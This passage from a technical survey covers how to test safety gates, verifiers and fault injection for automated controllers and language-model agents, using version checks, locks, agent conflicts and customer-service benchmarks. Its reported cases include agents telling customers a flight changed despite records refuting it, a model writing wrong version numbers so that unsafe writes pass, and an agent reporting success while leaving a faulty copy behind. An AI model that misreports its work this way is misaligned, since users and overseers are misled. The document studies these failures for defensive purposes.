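1. The controller reads "idle, version 17", and the software running the loop stores the number 17.
2. At the moment of release, the loop asks the database to mark the server "shutting down" only if its version is still 17.
3. The database compares and writes in one indivisible step. If the version is now 18, it refuses, and the loop starts again with a new reading.
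4. The job scheduler assigns no work to servers marked "shutting down", so the loop can now cut the power.

Without the last step, compare-and-set would protect the record but not the server, because a job could still arrive between the database write and the power cut. Liu and colleagues use a release check of this kind in their wireless controller, comparing versions before dispatch. A later section examines trials of this check.

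Zhang and colleagues tested the comparison on 300 constructed approvals. Without it, the system overwrote newer content in all 160 cases where the file had changed since approval. With it, the system blocked all 160 overwrites and still carried out the 140 approvals that were valid for the current version.

Whether a version check prevents unsafe writes depends on where the stored version number comes from. Zheng and colleagues compared the number that the language model wrote into its proposal with the number that the surrounding software recorded when it served the reading. In their tests, checks using the recorded number allowed no unsafe writes, while checks using the model's number allowed them in 4.9% of decisions. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. If the model reads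 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change then raises the version to 18, the numbers match and the unsafe write is allowed.

Even a correct version number tracks changes only to its own record. Checking the version of server 12's record therefore misses the failure of server 13, and it blocks the shutdown after a harmless correction to server 12's location.

A lease prevents changes instead of detecting them. The controller asks a lock service for the exclusive right to server 12 for, say, 30 seconds. Once it has the lease, it reads the server's status and acts if the server is idle. It reads the status after getting the lease because an earlier reading may be out of date. Other controllers have to wait until the lease ends.

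This works only if everyone who can change the server asks for the lease first. A controller may also fail to detect that its lease has expired. If it freezes for 40 seconds, another controller may take over the server, and the first may then resume and act as if it still held the lease. Numbering the leases prevents this if the power switch rejects any command with an outdated number. Zhang and colleagues take the same idea from the lock service Chubby and apply it to computer memory. A late error report may name a memory block that the system has since given to another request. Because the block's address is the same, the report would disrupt the wrong request unless it also included the number of the allocation it refers to.

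Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this approach that uses a briefly held database lock. The agent's transaction locked the record, read it, checked it and wrote the change, while conflicting changes had to wait. This produced no unsafe writes and no false refusals under the conditions the guards were designed for. But the transaction took the lock only after the agent had produced its proposal. Holding the lock while a language model generates a proposal or a person reviews it would block conflicting changes during that time too.

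A fresh read looks up the current state again before release. If the read is a separate step, the state can still change before the write. A database can close this gap by checking the conditions as part of the write, as in "mark server 12 as shutting down if it has no jobs and no reservations". Only the listed conditions matter, so harmless changes such as the corrected location don't block the write. However, the check misses anything not listed and can't cover information held outside the database. When Zheng and colleagues checked permissions in a separate service before writing, 9.1% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the permission could lapse between the check and the write. A fresh read also has to come from the authoritative record, since a backup copy may lag behind.

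### Three ways to make a reading stale

Testers can delay a message, replay an old snapshot or change the environment after the controller has read it. All three leave the controller with outdated information, but they test different defences.

| Injection | What the controller receives | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a message | Old content with its original timestamp | The age limit |
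| Replay an old snapshot with a new timestamp | Old content that looks recent | A version comparison or a fresh read from another source |
| Change the world after the reading | Content that was correct and recent | The check at the moment of release |

Small details can change what each injection tests. If the gate records when a message arrives instead of when the feed sent it, a message delayed by ten minutes still has a measured age of zero. If the injector also replays the old snapshot to the source used for the release check, the version numbers match and the comparison finds nothing. A later section covers the related case where several verifiers share the same stale evidence.

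To save computing time, Wu and colleagues screen out weak faults before running a simulation. They calculate the minimum value that the information's age will reach at its peak, and keep a fault only if this exceeds the application's age limit B. If messages normally take L seconds to arrive and the sender transmits one every T seconds, then

- an extra delay of d seconds produces a peak age of at least L + d;
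- dropping k messages in a row produces a peak age of at least kT + L.

For instance, a system might send a message every 0.1 seconds, with a normal latency of 0.02 seconds and a limit of 0.5 seconds. Dropping four messages guarantees an age of only 0.42 seconds, while dropping five guarantees 0.52 seconds, so the screen requires five.

The screen removes the delays that an age check cannot detect, so the remaining tests will not reveal a limit that is too generous. The calculation is slightly conservative because the age keeps rising until the next message arrives. Four dropped messages could also briefly push the age to 0.52 seconds.

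A message can also exceed the age limit without violating the safety criterion, because the application may notice that the message is old and fall back to safe behaviour. Only 7 of the 50 scenarios with faults initially caused a failure that the shadow car avoided. Wu and colleagues found that the applications could detect or tolerate most missing and delayed messages, but wrong content that looked current was more likely to change the car's behaviour.

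Some faults came at the wrong time to cause a failure. In one scenario, the traffic-light message froze only after the car had decided to stop. When a language model rewrote the scenario so that the freeze covered the decision, the car entered the junction on red while its shadow stopped. Revisions like this and an automatic search over fault timing, distances and speeds raised the number of scenarios with failures from 7 to 32. The search ran on a simplified simulator, so some of these failures may not occur in the full one.

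### Harmless changes as a control

Zheng and colleagues paired each harmful change with a harmless one, because a test that injects only harmful changes cannot distinguish a good gate from one that refuses after every change. In one pair, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes promoting it to the official version. Before the write, either the validation result changes to "failed" or someone updates an audit field, which is harmless. Both changes raise the version from 17 to 18. The test also includes changes to monitoring data that leave the version at 17.

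The test applied this design to 16 operations, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access rights. It ran each guard through 3,520 scripted decisions and forced every change to occur in the gap before the write. The table gives all rates as shares of these decisions. The last column is the 54.5% of decisions that were safe to carry out, minus the false refusals.

| Guard refuses if | Unsafe-commit rate | False refusals | Safe-commit yield |
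|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no guard) | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Anything in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| The record's version has changed | 0% | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 54.5% |

All three guards stopped every harmful change in this part of the test. Of the 1,600 decisions with a harmless change, the first guard blocked all, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none. Zheng and colleagues report a higher measure of success, "safe completion", which also counts cases where another program had already produced the desired result. It reaches 74.4% for the condition guard.

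A version guard blocks whenever the version changes, so the 80% is the share of harmless changes that the test designers made to the record itself, and it is weak evidence about version checks in general. In a separate experiment with randomly timed changes, the version guard's false refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the proportion of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. If server 12's record included a "last seen" time that the system updated every second, a version guard would refuse almost every shutdown.

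The condition guard's perfect score is also partly due to the guard and the scorer applying essentially the same list of requirements. A harder test used five hazards that were not on the guard's list, such as an approval that expires or a quota that runs out after the reading. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped three, because those hazards changed the record itself, and missed the two in which the change happened in another table. A version check can therefore catch hazards that nobody thought to list, which is an advantage over the condition guard despite the version check's false refusals.

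Adding the missing condition does not always solve the problem. In one of the five hazards, an agent deletes a file that another job has just started to use. Allowing the deletion only if no job refers to the file prevented this when the reference was already in the database. But when another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. These deletions stopped only after both programs were required to take the same lock first.

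Zheng and colleagues also compared the guards on proposals from real language models. They collected 3,456 proposals from three small models and replayed each one under every guard in the same scenario, so differences in the results come from the guards and not from the models' randomness. Without a guard, 39.3% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The three guards again let no unsafe writes through, and they wrongly refused 39.2%, 31.5% and 0% of all decisions.

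Replay cannot show how an agent responds to a refusal, so a further experiment had the models say what they would do next. Every change in this experiment was harmful, so repeating the action was never safe. When the models learned only that the version had changed and received a reading from a backup copy, they tried again in 48.2% of cases. The retry rate fell to 26.6% when they received the authoritative state instead, and to 1.6% when the refusal named the failed condition and its current value. A good explanation therefore greatly reduces the number of unsafe attempts, though the guard would still have to block those that remain.

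### Removing one line from a guard

If no stale data gets through, the guard may have stopped it, or something else may have stopped it first. Removing the guard and repeating the fault can show which. In their study of AI runtimes, Zhang and colleagues did this with vLLM, software that runs language models for many users at once. When vLLM interrupts a request, for example to free up memory, output from a step already in progress can still arrive, and a guard in the scheduler discards it.

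The researchers replaced one instruction in the guard so that the program kept processing the late output instead of skipping it. They confirmed that the two copies of the program differed only in that line. The guard was active in all six fault cases and inactive in the fault-free controls. For one way of handling failures, they also planted an output token, a short piece of text, from a failed step. The original program neither delivered nor stored the token, while the altered program did both. This is strong evidence that the line stops the stale token, though it doesn't show how often such tokens occur in practice.

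It also does not show that the guard covers every kind of stale state. vLLM keeps intermediate results in a cache so that requests with the same opening text can share them. After an interrupted load, the cache's index still listed entries that the system had never finished writing. In all ten runs, a second customer's request used these entries, and the model generated a tool call naming the wrong customer. The experiment did not execute the calls. A guard against late output does not catch a wrong index, so the tester has to inject both kinds of fault.

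### Marks left by the injector

An injected fault can be easier to find than a natural one because the injection leaves a trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own benchmark, *CatchBench*, which tests methods for detecting failures in the records of language-model agents. They started with 188 successful programming runs. In each run's record, a step that uses a file links to an earlier step that used the same file. In 82 runs, they simulated a stale read by changing one link to point to an older step on the file instead of the latest one.

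In the original records, every such link pointed to the immediately preceding step on the same file, because the software that built the records always linked steps that way. A simple check for broken links therefore found all 82 injected faults and raised no false alarms on the 188 unedited runs, even though it does not test whether a step used outdated information. A detector trained on these data could learn the same shortcut, score perfectly and then fail on real stale reads.

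Methods that did not use the shortcut performed poorly. A method that read the records step by step and looked for unusually long links caught 12.2% of the stale reads, at a false-alarm rate of about 6%. A version that adjusted for the normal link length in each run caught 6.1%, no better than a control that had no information about the fault.

Zhao and colleagues require an injected fault to pass five tests before they treat results on it as evidence:

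- It must correspond to a documented kind of failure.
- A method that looks only for traces of the injection must not find it easily.
- The edited runs must resemble unedited ones overall.
- The correct answers must not come from a detector.
- People must confirm that the fault is real.

The stale links fail the second test, and nobody has yet carried out the fifth. A second version of the benchmark removes the telltale mark by changing a value in the record and rebuilding the links from the new values. But only 6 of its 660 runs contained a suitable place for a stale read, too few for a useful test.

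The same thing can happen with server 12. If the injector replays an old status message, it may also repeat that message's serial number. A detector that looks for repeated numbers would catch every injection but miss a frozen sensor whose messages are still numbered correctly. Changing the world after the reading avoids the repeated serial number, because the status message is genuine.

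## Conflict: competing commands and contradictory evidence

Benchmarks use "conflict" for two different situations. The first is a conflict between commands, as when a power controller orders server 12 to shut down while the job scheduler assigns it a job. Either command would be fine alone, but together they lose the job. The second is a conflict between pieces of evidence, as when the status feed lists server 12 as idle while its power meter shows full load, so at least one reading must be wrong.

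Better information helps with contradictory readings, because the server is either busy or it isn't, but it may not help with competing commands. Both controllers can have complete information about server 12 and still issue conflicting commands, so someone has to decide which command takes priority.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In open radio networks, operators can install control programs, called xApps, from different companies on the same controller. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) lists three types of conflict between their commands, based on the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the standard. The examples in the table are illustrative.

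| Type | Definition | Radio network | Server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two commands change the same setting | One app raises a cell's transmit power and another lowers it | One controller switches server 12 off and another switches it on |
| Indirect | Two commands change different settings that affect the same thing | One app changes the transmit power and another the antenna's tilt, and both shift the area the cell covers | One controller reduces cooling and another moves jobs into the room, and both raise the temperature |
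| Implicit | Programs with different goals interfere in a way that isn't obvious | An energy-saving app and a handover app each meet their own target, but calls drop | One program stores backups on idle servers, and another switches idle servers off |

A gate can detect a direct conflict before release by checking whether two pending commands change the same setting. According to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), detecting indirect conflicts requires observing the combined effect after the apps have acted, and detecting implicit conflicts often requires monitoring the network over time. That is too late if an action can't be undone, so to prevent an indirect conflict, a gate needs a model of which settings affect which quantities.

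*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) notes that the boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts is unclear. It calls a conflict implicit if the changed setting has no explicit link to the performance measure that suffers, so the type depends partly on what engineers have written down. Once someone documents that idle servers hold backups, the last conflict in the table arguably becomes indirect. A tester who injects an implicit conflict therefore has to keep the link out of the gate's model, because otherwise the gate can look it up.

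Operators cannot rely on choosing compatible apps because the apps come from different vendors who, as *QACM* (2024) notes, typically don't share information with each other. One alternative is to test the apps first. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a sandbox that profiles apps under controlled conditions and measures the severity of their conflicts statistically, though its results cover only the conditions tested.

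### Two agents that never change the same record

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a conflict between two language-model agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software runs and restarts services automatically. It happened as follows:

1. A faulty update has left three services on a bad version, including one called geo. Agent A lists the services and finds these three.
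2. Agent B has the task of preparing a trial copy of geo for the next release. It reads geo's version, which is still the bad one, and creates a copy with that version.
3. Agent A repairs the three services on its list. The copy isn't on the list, because it didn't exist when A made it.
4. Both agents report success.

The cluster now contains a copy with the bad version, and that copy will start to receive customers' traffic at the next release. This could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. B would have copied the repaired version if A had gone first, and A would have found the copy and repaired it too if B had gone first. Agent A did see the copy in its final check, but judged it to be outside its task.

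The version comparison from the previous section would accept both agents' writes if it covered only individual service records. Geo's record had not changed between B reading it and creating the copy, or between A reading it and repairing geo. Only the list of services had changed, so the check would have to cover the whole list. Giving each agent its own records to write wouldn't prevent the conflict either, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

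### Locks, priorities and blocked work

Locks prevent such conflicts by making agents wait. Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps the locks until it finishes. In the Kubernetes case, these locks caused a deadlock. B could not create the copy because A had locked the list of services, and A could not repair geo because B had locked geo's record. The system broke the deadlock by cancelling B and discarding its work. B then had to wait for A to finish before starting again.

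Optimistic control lets both agents run and checks for conflicts at the end. If one agent read anything that the other has since changed, the system discards the first agent's work and restarts it. B had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so A's repairs forced B to restart, and B lost about 32 seconds.

Lyu and colleagues propose a fixed order instead. The system ranks the agents at launch, and when an earlier agent changes something a later one has read, the later agent receives a notice and decides what to repair. In this case, B corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest. They compared the methods on ten workloads, including this case, with ten trials of each.

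| Method | Time in the Kubernetes case | Correct end state in that case | Average speed on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Fixed order with notices | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of all trials ended correctly. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial and lost nearly all the time gained by working in parallel. Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn. The fixed order used 1.15 times as many, but in five of its 100 trials an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. Locks don't depend on that judgement. The system therefore waits for all earlier agents to finish before taking an irreversible action, such as a payment.

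These figures probably overstate the overhead of locking in ordinary operation. Lyu and colleagues designed the ten workloads to make the agents collide, and language models hold locks for longer because they take a long time to produce a decision. A rule that runs in milliseconds would hardly block server 12.

In the locking scheme of *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), an operation that fails to get a lock is lost. This saves the model's computing time, but someone has to notice that the work is missing. The same paper tested snapshot isolation, which checks for conflicts when an agent writes. In 3 of 100 sessions, an agent read an outdated support ticket and passed its decision to another agent without writing anything, so the check never ran.

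Rejecting outdated writes can also leave two agents endlessly invalidating each other's work. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) therefore gives a rejected agent a short reservation on the file it wanted to change. The wireless controller examined in a later section also uses reservations.

Open radio networks use arbitration. *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (2023) describes a component that receives competing requests and selects one. The simplest rule is a fixed priority, such as "the scheduler always overrides the power controller". This rule can keep the lower-ranked program from ever acting. If the scheduler reserves server 12 every few minutes, the power controller may never be able to shut it down, and the server stays on all night.

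Without a rule for competing commands, the last one usually wins. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry this way, and some of their work silently disappeared in each of the 20 trials.

### Deciding the right outcome before the run

To score a conflict between commands, the tester needs to know more than the true state of the server. Suppose the shutdown of server 12 and the assignment of a job reach the gate together. Several outcomes could be right:

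- The job should win, because no other server can run it.
- The shutdown should win, because the server is overheating and the job can run elsewhere.
- Neither should go ahead, because the choice belongs to a person.
- Either may go ahead, but not both.

The injector has to specify one of these in advance, along with the facts that justify it. Otherwise, the tester can later justify whatever the gate did.

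The choice also changes the rates. Suppose a test contains 100 conflicting pairs, or 200 proposals, and the job should win every time. A perfect gate carries out 100 commands and blocks 100, so its safe-commit yield is 50%, the highest possible. A gate that picks winners at random gets about half the pairs wrong, so its unsafe-commit rate and yield are both about 25%, and it makes about 50 false refusals. If the tester had ruled that either command may win, the random gate would score as well as the perfect one. If the tester had labeled all 200 commands safe because each is valid alone, a gate that releases everything would score best, despite losing 100 jobs.

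Lyu and colleagues decided before the runs that a result would pass only if it matched what the agents would have produced one after the other, in either order. For example, suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. Running them in turn gives x = 4 and y = 2, or x = 2 and y = 4. If both agents read before either writes, the result is x = 4 and y = 4, which fails because it matches neither order.

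This criterion doesn't settle the dispute over server 12. If the two commands are already fixed, running them one after the other loses the job in either order. The criterion works for agents because the second agent can see what the first has done and change its plan. Lyu and colleagues therefore assume that each agent can still do its task whatever the order.

The tester also has to make sure that the conflict occurs. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* notes that installing several apps on a radio controller does not guarantee one. An injector can hold back the first command until the second is ready, then confirm from the log that both were pending at once. As with stale state, the test needs harmless controls, here pairs of commands that affect the same server without conflicting.

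### Faulty coordination between agents

Language-model agents coordinate in ordinary language, so an injector can create conflicts by editing their instructions and messages. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, defined 15 fault types, seven of which affect coordination:

- **Role ambiguity** combines two roles, such as developer and tester, in one agent's instructions.
- **Blind trust** tells an agent to accept everything another agent sends.
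- **Instruction conflict** adds requirements to the user's task that contradict each other.
- **Instruction ambiguity** makes the task vague.
- **Message storms, cycles and misdirected broadcasts** repeat messages, send them round in circles or deliver them to the wrong agents.

The tests covered three systems, each run with GPT-5 (2025) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). MetaGPT passes programming tasks down a line of agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends wrong answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents work together on shopping tasks. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves when a fault is injected.

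| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Instruction conflict or ambiguity | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Message faults | Above 93% | Not applicable |

Message faults did little harm to MetaGPT because its ordinary program code discards repeated messages and breaks cycles. Without such a filter, a valid command can conflict with its own copies. In one example, an agent asks another to turn to the next page of a website. The injector delivers the message three times, and the browser ends up on page 7 instead of page 5.

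The low scores for instruction conflicts are harder to interpret. One injected task asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 but caps the discount at $5. Jia and colleagues treat the task as impossible, because 10% of such an order is always more than $10, and want the agents to ask the user which rule to change. But a program that takes $5 off every order over $100 arguably follows both rules. If the benchmark's original tests determine success, the agents pass only by ignoring the added cap. Asking, applying the cap and ignoring it are all defensible, so the score means little unless the tester has specified which response is correct.

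A similar problem arises with blind trust, where the injector instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept all answers without checking them and then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway. Jia and colleagues conclude that greater capability can reduce robustness. The result fits their conclusion, but it comes from only two models, and a judge that ignores its instructions could do harm when the instructions are right.

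Each system also attempted each task only once, so moderate scores are hard to interpret. Camel solved 33–38% of its tasks without faults and scored 61–70% under role ambiguity. Some tasks it solved once might have failed on a second attempt even without a fault, and repeating the fault-free run would have shown how many.

### What counts as evidence against a fault

Contradictory evidence needs a different response from most failures. Babu and Agrawal recommend cross-checking the sources instead of repeating the call. Cross-checking works only if the second source can refute the first, and *SSCBench*, by He and colleagues, describes when it can. For example, evidence against a false report that a flight change succeeded must meet five conditions to be valid.

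| Condition | Requirement | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the one that gave the false report | The customer's memory of the booking |
| Entity | The evidence concerns the same thing | Another customer's reservation |
| Scope | It concerns the state or request in the false report | The same reservation, read before the attempted change |
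| Independence | The injector has not altered its source to match the fault | A second record that the injector also edited to show the new flight |
| Sufficiency | With what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it contradicts the report | A record that lists flights only by codes the agent cannot interpret |

Knowledge that only the tester has doesn't count towards sufficiency. In the server example, a power reading of 300 watts refutes "idle" only if the agent knows that an idle server draws much less. Independence doesn't require a separate message, because a single reply can contain both a false value and the information that refutes it.

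Even a valid reading does not show what the failed attempt did if another program changed the reservation between the attempt and the reading.

### Before or after the first use

The flight change shows why timing matters. Once the booking tool has falsely reported success, the agent can check by reading the reservation, which still shows the old flight. The run can then continue in three ways:

- **Late evidence:** the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, and only then reads the reservation.
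- **Timely evidence:** the agent reads the reservation, which shows the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed.
- **No evidence:** the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and never reads the reservation.

The customer receives the same false message whether the agent never checked, checked too late, or saw evidence refuting the claim before making it. In the first two cases, the agent trusted a confirmation that nothing it had seen contradicted.

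He and colleagues define the order with three points in the run. The false report reaches the agent at T<sub>F</sub>, the counterevidence is complete at T<sub>E</sub>, and the agent first uses the affected fact at T<sub>S</sub>. A use is any message, tool call or handover whose content depends on that fact, whether or not the agent gets it right. Looking the fact up doesn't count. The evidence is timely if

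T<sub>E</sub> < T<sub>S</sub>

They also record the first wrong use, T<sub>U</sub>, because an agent might first mention the fact with a suitable caveat and rely on it only later. In the main analysis, the evidence never arrived between these two points, so using T<sub>U</sub> instead would not have changed which wrong uses count as timely.

A case entered the benchmark only if He and colleagues could show that at least one permitted sequence of steps brings the evidence to the agent before first use. An agent might not follow that sequence, so each run has to be examined separately.

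### The runs and the central count

The benchmark uses τ-bench, a simulated customer-service environment with a shop and an airline. It has four fault operators, with 30 cases each:

- **ReturnDate** moves a return flight to an earlier date. The outbound flight in the same record refutes it, because nobody can return before leaving.
- **PaySource** changes the type of payment method. The payment identifier in the same record refutes it, provided the agent knows how the two relate.
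- **ItemOption** replaces the option a customer ordered, such as a colour, with another. The product catalogue refutes it once the agent has linked the right entry to the order.
- **WriteEffect** suppresses a flight change and reports success.

He and colleagues tested five agent configurations, based on two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Three ran each case up to three times, and the other two ran it once. They injected faults only into tasks that the configuration had already solved without one. The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs. The main analysis uses only the first run of each case. An agent "adopts" a fault if it relies on the false information at least once.

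| Operator | Runs with timely evidence | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption figure for ItemOption leaves out control cases and runs with an unclear outcome.

In WriteEffect, agents adopted the fault in 101 runs. They never saw the counterevidence in 57 of these runs and eventually saw it in 44. In 17 of those 44, it arrived before the first use. In the other 27 it arrived only afterwards, so it would be wrong to cite those 27 as cases of agents ignoring evidence.

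A false confirmation led to a false statement or action in 101 of 141 runs (72%). But agents could disregard contradictory evidence only in the 57 runs where they had it in time, and they did so in 17 of those (30%). The false confirmation misled the agent in all 84 other runs, which is unsurprising because the agent had a report of success and nothing that contradicted it.

The configurations also differed in whether they saw the counterevidence. One version of GPT-5.6 read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the counterevidence in its 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. It would rank far behind on adoption, but these runs don't test how it handles contradictory evidence.

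### How far the argument goes

The figure of 17 covers only one operator, so it does not show that agents rarely overlook timely evidence. In all 149 ReturnDate runs, agents adopted the fault even though the refuting date was in the same record as the false one. Together with the 17, the 89 adoptions under PaySource and the 15 under ItemOption, this makes 270 adoptions despite timely evidence.

The ReturnDate result also exposes a weakness in the definition, because "despite timely evidence" covers both agents that noticed the contradiction and continued and agents that never noticed it. Evidence counts as having arrived once it is in the text the model receives, even if the contradiction is easy to miss. To notice an impossible pair of dates, the agent must compare them, and the task may give it no reason to do so.

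For a claim about the whole loop, the relevant figure is 101 of 141, because a customer can arrive for the wrong flight whether the agent ignored the reservation or never checked it. The two failures need different remedies. If the agent doesn't check, the gate can read the reservation after every change and supply the result, but if the agent checks and carries on regardless, the gate has to block the message.

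He and colleagues did not assign the timing at random, so the difference between 30% and 100% adoption does not measure how much early evidence helps. Agents that check may also be more careful in other ways. When a further experiment removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 runs to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A small change in the test's interface can therefore greatly change the adoption rate, though the cue might also have made agents more cautious generally. A stronger test would deliver the refuting record itself at a random moment before or after the agent's first use.

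A separate measure is whether the agent still endorsed the false report at the end of the run. It did in 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence and 1 of the 27 with late evidence. The 17 include only runs in which the evidence had already failed to change the agent's course, so this comparison doesn't show that late evidence works better. A later change of position also doesn't undo an earlier action. An agent can send the customer a correction, but if it learns that server 12 was busy only after cutting the power, the job is already lost.

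Finding the first use also takes careful labelling. Three reviewers independently examined 120 runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The benchmark's automatic labels matched the reviewers on the order of events in 66 of 70 cases. More general tools for analysing agent records did much worse, and the best found the exact step of the first wrong use in about half the cases. One tool reported adoption in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent had not adopted the fault. Detecting false information in a run is apparently much easier than establishing whether the agent relied on it.

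The gate's own verifiers can also contradict each other, a case covered in the next section. SSCBench includes only faults that some accessible source can refute. If server 12's status feed freezes and the gate has no other source, no contradiction appears.

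## Faults in the verifier

Before each shutdown of server 12, the gate calls a checker that searches the job queue. The checker is software and can fail too. Someone testing the gate has to sort the checker's failures by effect, because the gate can respond only to what it receives from the checker. Sorting them by cause, such as a bug, a crash or a slow network, is useful for repairing the checker.

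### Failing closed and failing open

A gate that fails closed releases an action only if it has a valid approval, while one that fails open releases the action unless it has a valid refusal. The two behave the same as long as the checker answers in time.

| Verifier fault | Gate that fails closed | Gate that fails open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong approval:** the server is busy and the checker reports "idle" | Releases the shutdown | Releases the shutdown | A lost job in both cases |
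| **Wrong refusal:** the server is idle and the checker reports "busy" | Blocks the shutdown | Blocks the shutdown | Wasted electricity in both cases |
| **Late answer:** the report arrives after the gate's time limit | Blocks the shutdown and discards the late report | Releases the shutdown at the time limit | Closed: safe shutdowns lost. Open: a refusal may arrive after the power cut |
| **No answer:** the checker has crashed | Blocks every shutdown until the checker recovers | Releases every shutdown unchecked | Closed: no savings during the outage. Open: every job the checker would have saved |
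| **Corrupted evidence:** the checker works correctly on an outdated copy of the queue | Follows the report | Follows the report | The same as a wrong approval or refusal, possibly repeated by every checker that reads the copy |

The choice between failing open and failing closed matters for only two of the five faults. Killing the verifier's process is the easiest fault to inject, but it gives no evidence about wrong approvals.

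The first section's example had 100 proposed shutdowns, 80 safe and 20 unsafe, and the gate carried out 70 of the safe ones and 4 of the unsafe ones. Suppose the checker is down for a random 5% of proposals. Failing closed gives an unsafe-commit rate of 3.8% and a safe-commit yield of 66.5%. Failing open gives 4.8% and 70.5%, so it carries out four more safe shutdowns for every additional unsafe one.

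That trade-off depends on outages being random. A job queue tends to respond slowly when it is full, which is also when servers are busy. If the five proposals during the outage were all unsafe, failing open would raise the unsafe-commit rate from 3% to 8% and gain nothing. Injecting outages only at random moments may therefore make failing open look better than it is.

Failing closed isn't always the safe choice either. If server 12 is overheating, blocking the shutdown can destroy it. *AGM* (Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a robot arm that has to repeat an action a set number of times, such as dropping five cubes into a bin. A verifier checks each grasp and placement before the robot moves on. If the verifier wrongly rejects a cube that is already in the bin, the robot may add one too many or get stuck on a step it has finished.

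Gao and colleagues therefore accept a bin placement even if the verifier gives it only a 5% probability of success. They require 50% for placements on a flat target, which the robot can redo. When they applied the stricter threshold to bin placements too, success on the bin task fell from 84% to 74%. The robot also moves on after two or three rejections in a row, whatever the verifier reports. This prevents a faulty verifier from stalling the task, but it can cause a miscount instead.

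Switching off both checks, which is equivalent to using a verifier that always approves, cut the robot's success rate from 100% to 32% when it had to place one cube on the target repeatedly. On the bin task, the rate fell only from 84% to 82%, because a cube released over the bin almost always lands in it. A broken verifier can therefore go unnoticed in a test where the policy rarely makes a mistake.

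To respond properly, the gate has to distinguish a refusal from a breakdown. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "incapacity", besides "pass" and "reject". A checker may return it only if it received a malformed request or one of its own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent's work is missing or unreadable, the verdict is "reject", since producing that work was the agent's job. The author of the agent's loop declares before the run which files belong to whom, so nobody has to guess after a failure. Without the third verdict, a log would record a crashed checker and a refusal in the same way, so a tester could not count false refusals correctly.

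### The arithmetic of voting

Adding verifiers can reduce wrong approvals. Suppose three verifiers each wrongly approve 10% of unsafe actions, and the gate releases an action only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, the gate releases 0.1% of unsafe actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each verifier's errors come from one shared cause, such as an outdated copy of the job queue that all three read. This cause makes all three approve 2% of unsafe actions together. For the remaining 98%, each verifier errs independently with probability 0.08 / 0.98, or 8.2%, which keeps its total at 10%. The share that gets through is

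0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.05%

This is about twenty times the rate for independent errors, although each verifier is exactly as accurate as before.

Requiring unanimity also increases wrong refusals, because a single refusal blocks an action. If each of the three verifiers independently refuses 10% of safe actions, all three approve only 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 72.9% of them, and the gate wrongly blocks the other 27.1%. The table assumes that each verifier wrongly approves 10% of unsafe actions and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. In the "shared" columns, a fifth of the errors of each kind have a common cause.

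| Rule | Unsafe actions approved, independent | Unsafe actions approved, shared | Safe actions refused, independent | Safe actions refused, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 2.05% | 27.1% | 24.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 36.0% |

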